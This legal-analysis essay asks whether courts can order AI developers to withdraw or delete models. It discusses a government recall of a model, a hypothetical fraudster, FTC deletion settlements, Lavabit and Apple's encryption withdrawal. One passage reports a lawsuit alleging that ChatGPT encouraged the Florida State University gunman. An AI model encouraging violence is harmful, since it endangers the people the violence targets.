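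Anthropic complained that the government was recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", in a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The model had been out for only three days, so that figure is probably the number of people who could use it, not the number who did. CEPA, a think tank, thought the shutdown had ended up hurting users who were defending computers against attack.

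In 2003, a court held that cutting off one car's emergency service went too far under the wiretap statute. Burdening millions of users to stop one man's letters therefore seems unlikely to be reasonable under the Act. The developer would also lose its income from the model, and a bond like those in the botnet cases would cover little of that loss.

Withdrawal is also unnecessary in the example, because the developer could suspend the man's account, delete his private version or add a filter. Rasser complains that the government has only "blunt tools" when someone finds a security problem in a model. A judge has more freedom and can specify which account or feature an order covers.

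The order might not stop the fraudster. He could move to a competitor's chatbot or run an open-weight model on his own computer. adakonig writes that a shutdown order "grips only what obeys" and expects such orders to push people toward open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI with export controls. These alternatives make it harder for prosecutors to show that they need an order against one model. Such an order could still be useful even if export controls fail, because restraining one fraudster is a much smaller aim than stopping the spread of advanced AI.

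If the man were already using an open-weight model, ordering its developer to withdraw it would do little to help enforce an injunction against him. The developer could take down the download page, but the man and everyone else who had downloaded the model would keep their copies.

A free-speech objection could strengthen the developer's case. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme that restricts access to a model would be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. They expect courts to accept such a scheme if it includes proper procedural safeguards. An ex parte order under the Act would have far fewer of these safeguards than a licensing statute.

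One can imagine a case for withdrawal. Suppose the man had set an AI agent running on thousands of accounts opened with stolen identities, and it was still emptying victims' savings. The developer might be unable to tell those accounts from genuine ones, just as Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. Only the developer could then stop the agent, by withdrawing the model, so its refusal would frustrate the court's injunction.

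A judge might understandably order a brief pause in those circumstances. But even then, the developer could probably stop opening new accounts, or disable the feature that lets agents make payments, while leaving the rest of the model running. In the original example, the answer is plainly no, because prosecutors would be using the Act to impose a loss as large as a penalty on a company they have not accused of breaking any law.

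### Suing the developer instead

If the developer is itself the defendant, the court can give it orders without asking whether it is too remote from somebody else's wrongdoing. But the plaintiff has to prove that the developer did something unlawful, and the remedy has to fit that wrong. An order covering the whole model may be appropriate if the developer's conduct affects all its users.

Florida's attorney general is trying this route in a suit filed in September 2026. He asked a court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The suit accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. Florida is asking for much more than a filter, but it will have to establish that OpenAI is legally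 responsible.

OpenAI has already contested that kind of responsibility in a separate case, in which a woman sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Even if that defense succeeds, OpenAI could not use it against an order under the Act, because the Act does not require the company to have done anything wrong. If judges allowed sweeping orders under the Act, a developer that had done nothing wrong could lose its model more easily than one accused of causing deaths.

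Federal regulators have already made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

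LawAI lists the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising ways to oversee advanced models. The deletion orders are useful precedents for such oversight, but they came from settlements, so no court had to decide how far the power goes. Nobody depended on those models the way people depend on a popular chatbot. The orders also stopped each company from profiting from data it had allegedly misused, a rationale that does not apply to a developer whose customer misused its product.

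It does apply to the fraudster's private version, which he trained on stolen records. A court could order him to give it up. The Act could then support an order requiring the developer to delete its copy, once prosecutors have saved the evidence they need. The developer would be carrying out a decision against the defendant, as a registry does when it takes away a domain, and no other customer would lose anything.

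### Companies that withdrew a service instead

A company ordered to alter its product may withdraw it instead, even if nobody requested that. Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, closed in 2013 after the government demanded its help with one customer, widely reported to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American surveillance. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, described these events in *In re Under Seal* (2014).

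In June 2013 a judge ordered Lavabit to help the FBI install a pen register, which for email records who is writing to whom. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not want to defeat his own encryption. The government then obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 customers. Levison offered to write a program that would collect only the one customer's data, for $2,000, but the government rejected the offer, partly because it wanted the data in real time. He then handed over the keys printed on 11 pages in type too small to use. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did two days later. He shut the service down on August 8.

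In the Lavabit case, the government relied on the pen register and stored-communications statutes, so the decision is not a precedent on the Act. The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling largely because Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, had not raised his main arguments in the trial court. A developer that receives an order should therefore raise its objections early.

The demand concerned one customer, but it led to the loss of email service for all of them. Levison's program would have been slower, and the government had reasons to distrust it, but it would not have affected the other customers. A judge considering request (b) should therefore ask the developer whether it would withdraw the product rather than alter it, and weigh the effect on other users. The judge probably could not make the developer keep offering a model it wanted to withdraw, because AI developers, unlike New York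 Telephone, have no duty to serve the public.

Apple withdrew one feature in Britain in 2025 and kept the rest of its service running. British law lets the government require a company to maintain the ability to provide data. According to press reports, officials used that power in January to demand access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading most of what a customer stores in iCloud. The demand reportedly covered customers worldwide. On February 21 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and announced that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off.

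Apple avoided building a way around its encryption, but British customers lost that protection, so Apple can read their backups and must hand them over in response to a valid legal demand. The government therefore got much of what it wanted at home, but not the access to data abroad that it had reportedly sought. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and in October the Financial Times reported a new demand limited to British users.

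An AI developer would have more leverage than Apple had. When Apple removed the encryption setting, officials could reach the data they wanted, but if a developer withdrew a model rather than remove its safeguards, officials who wanted an unrestricted version would have no model to use.
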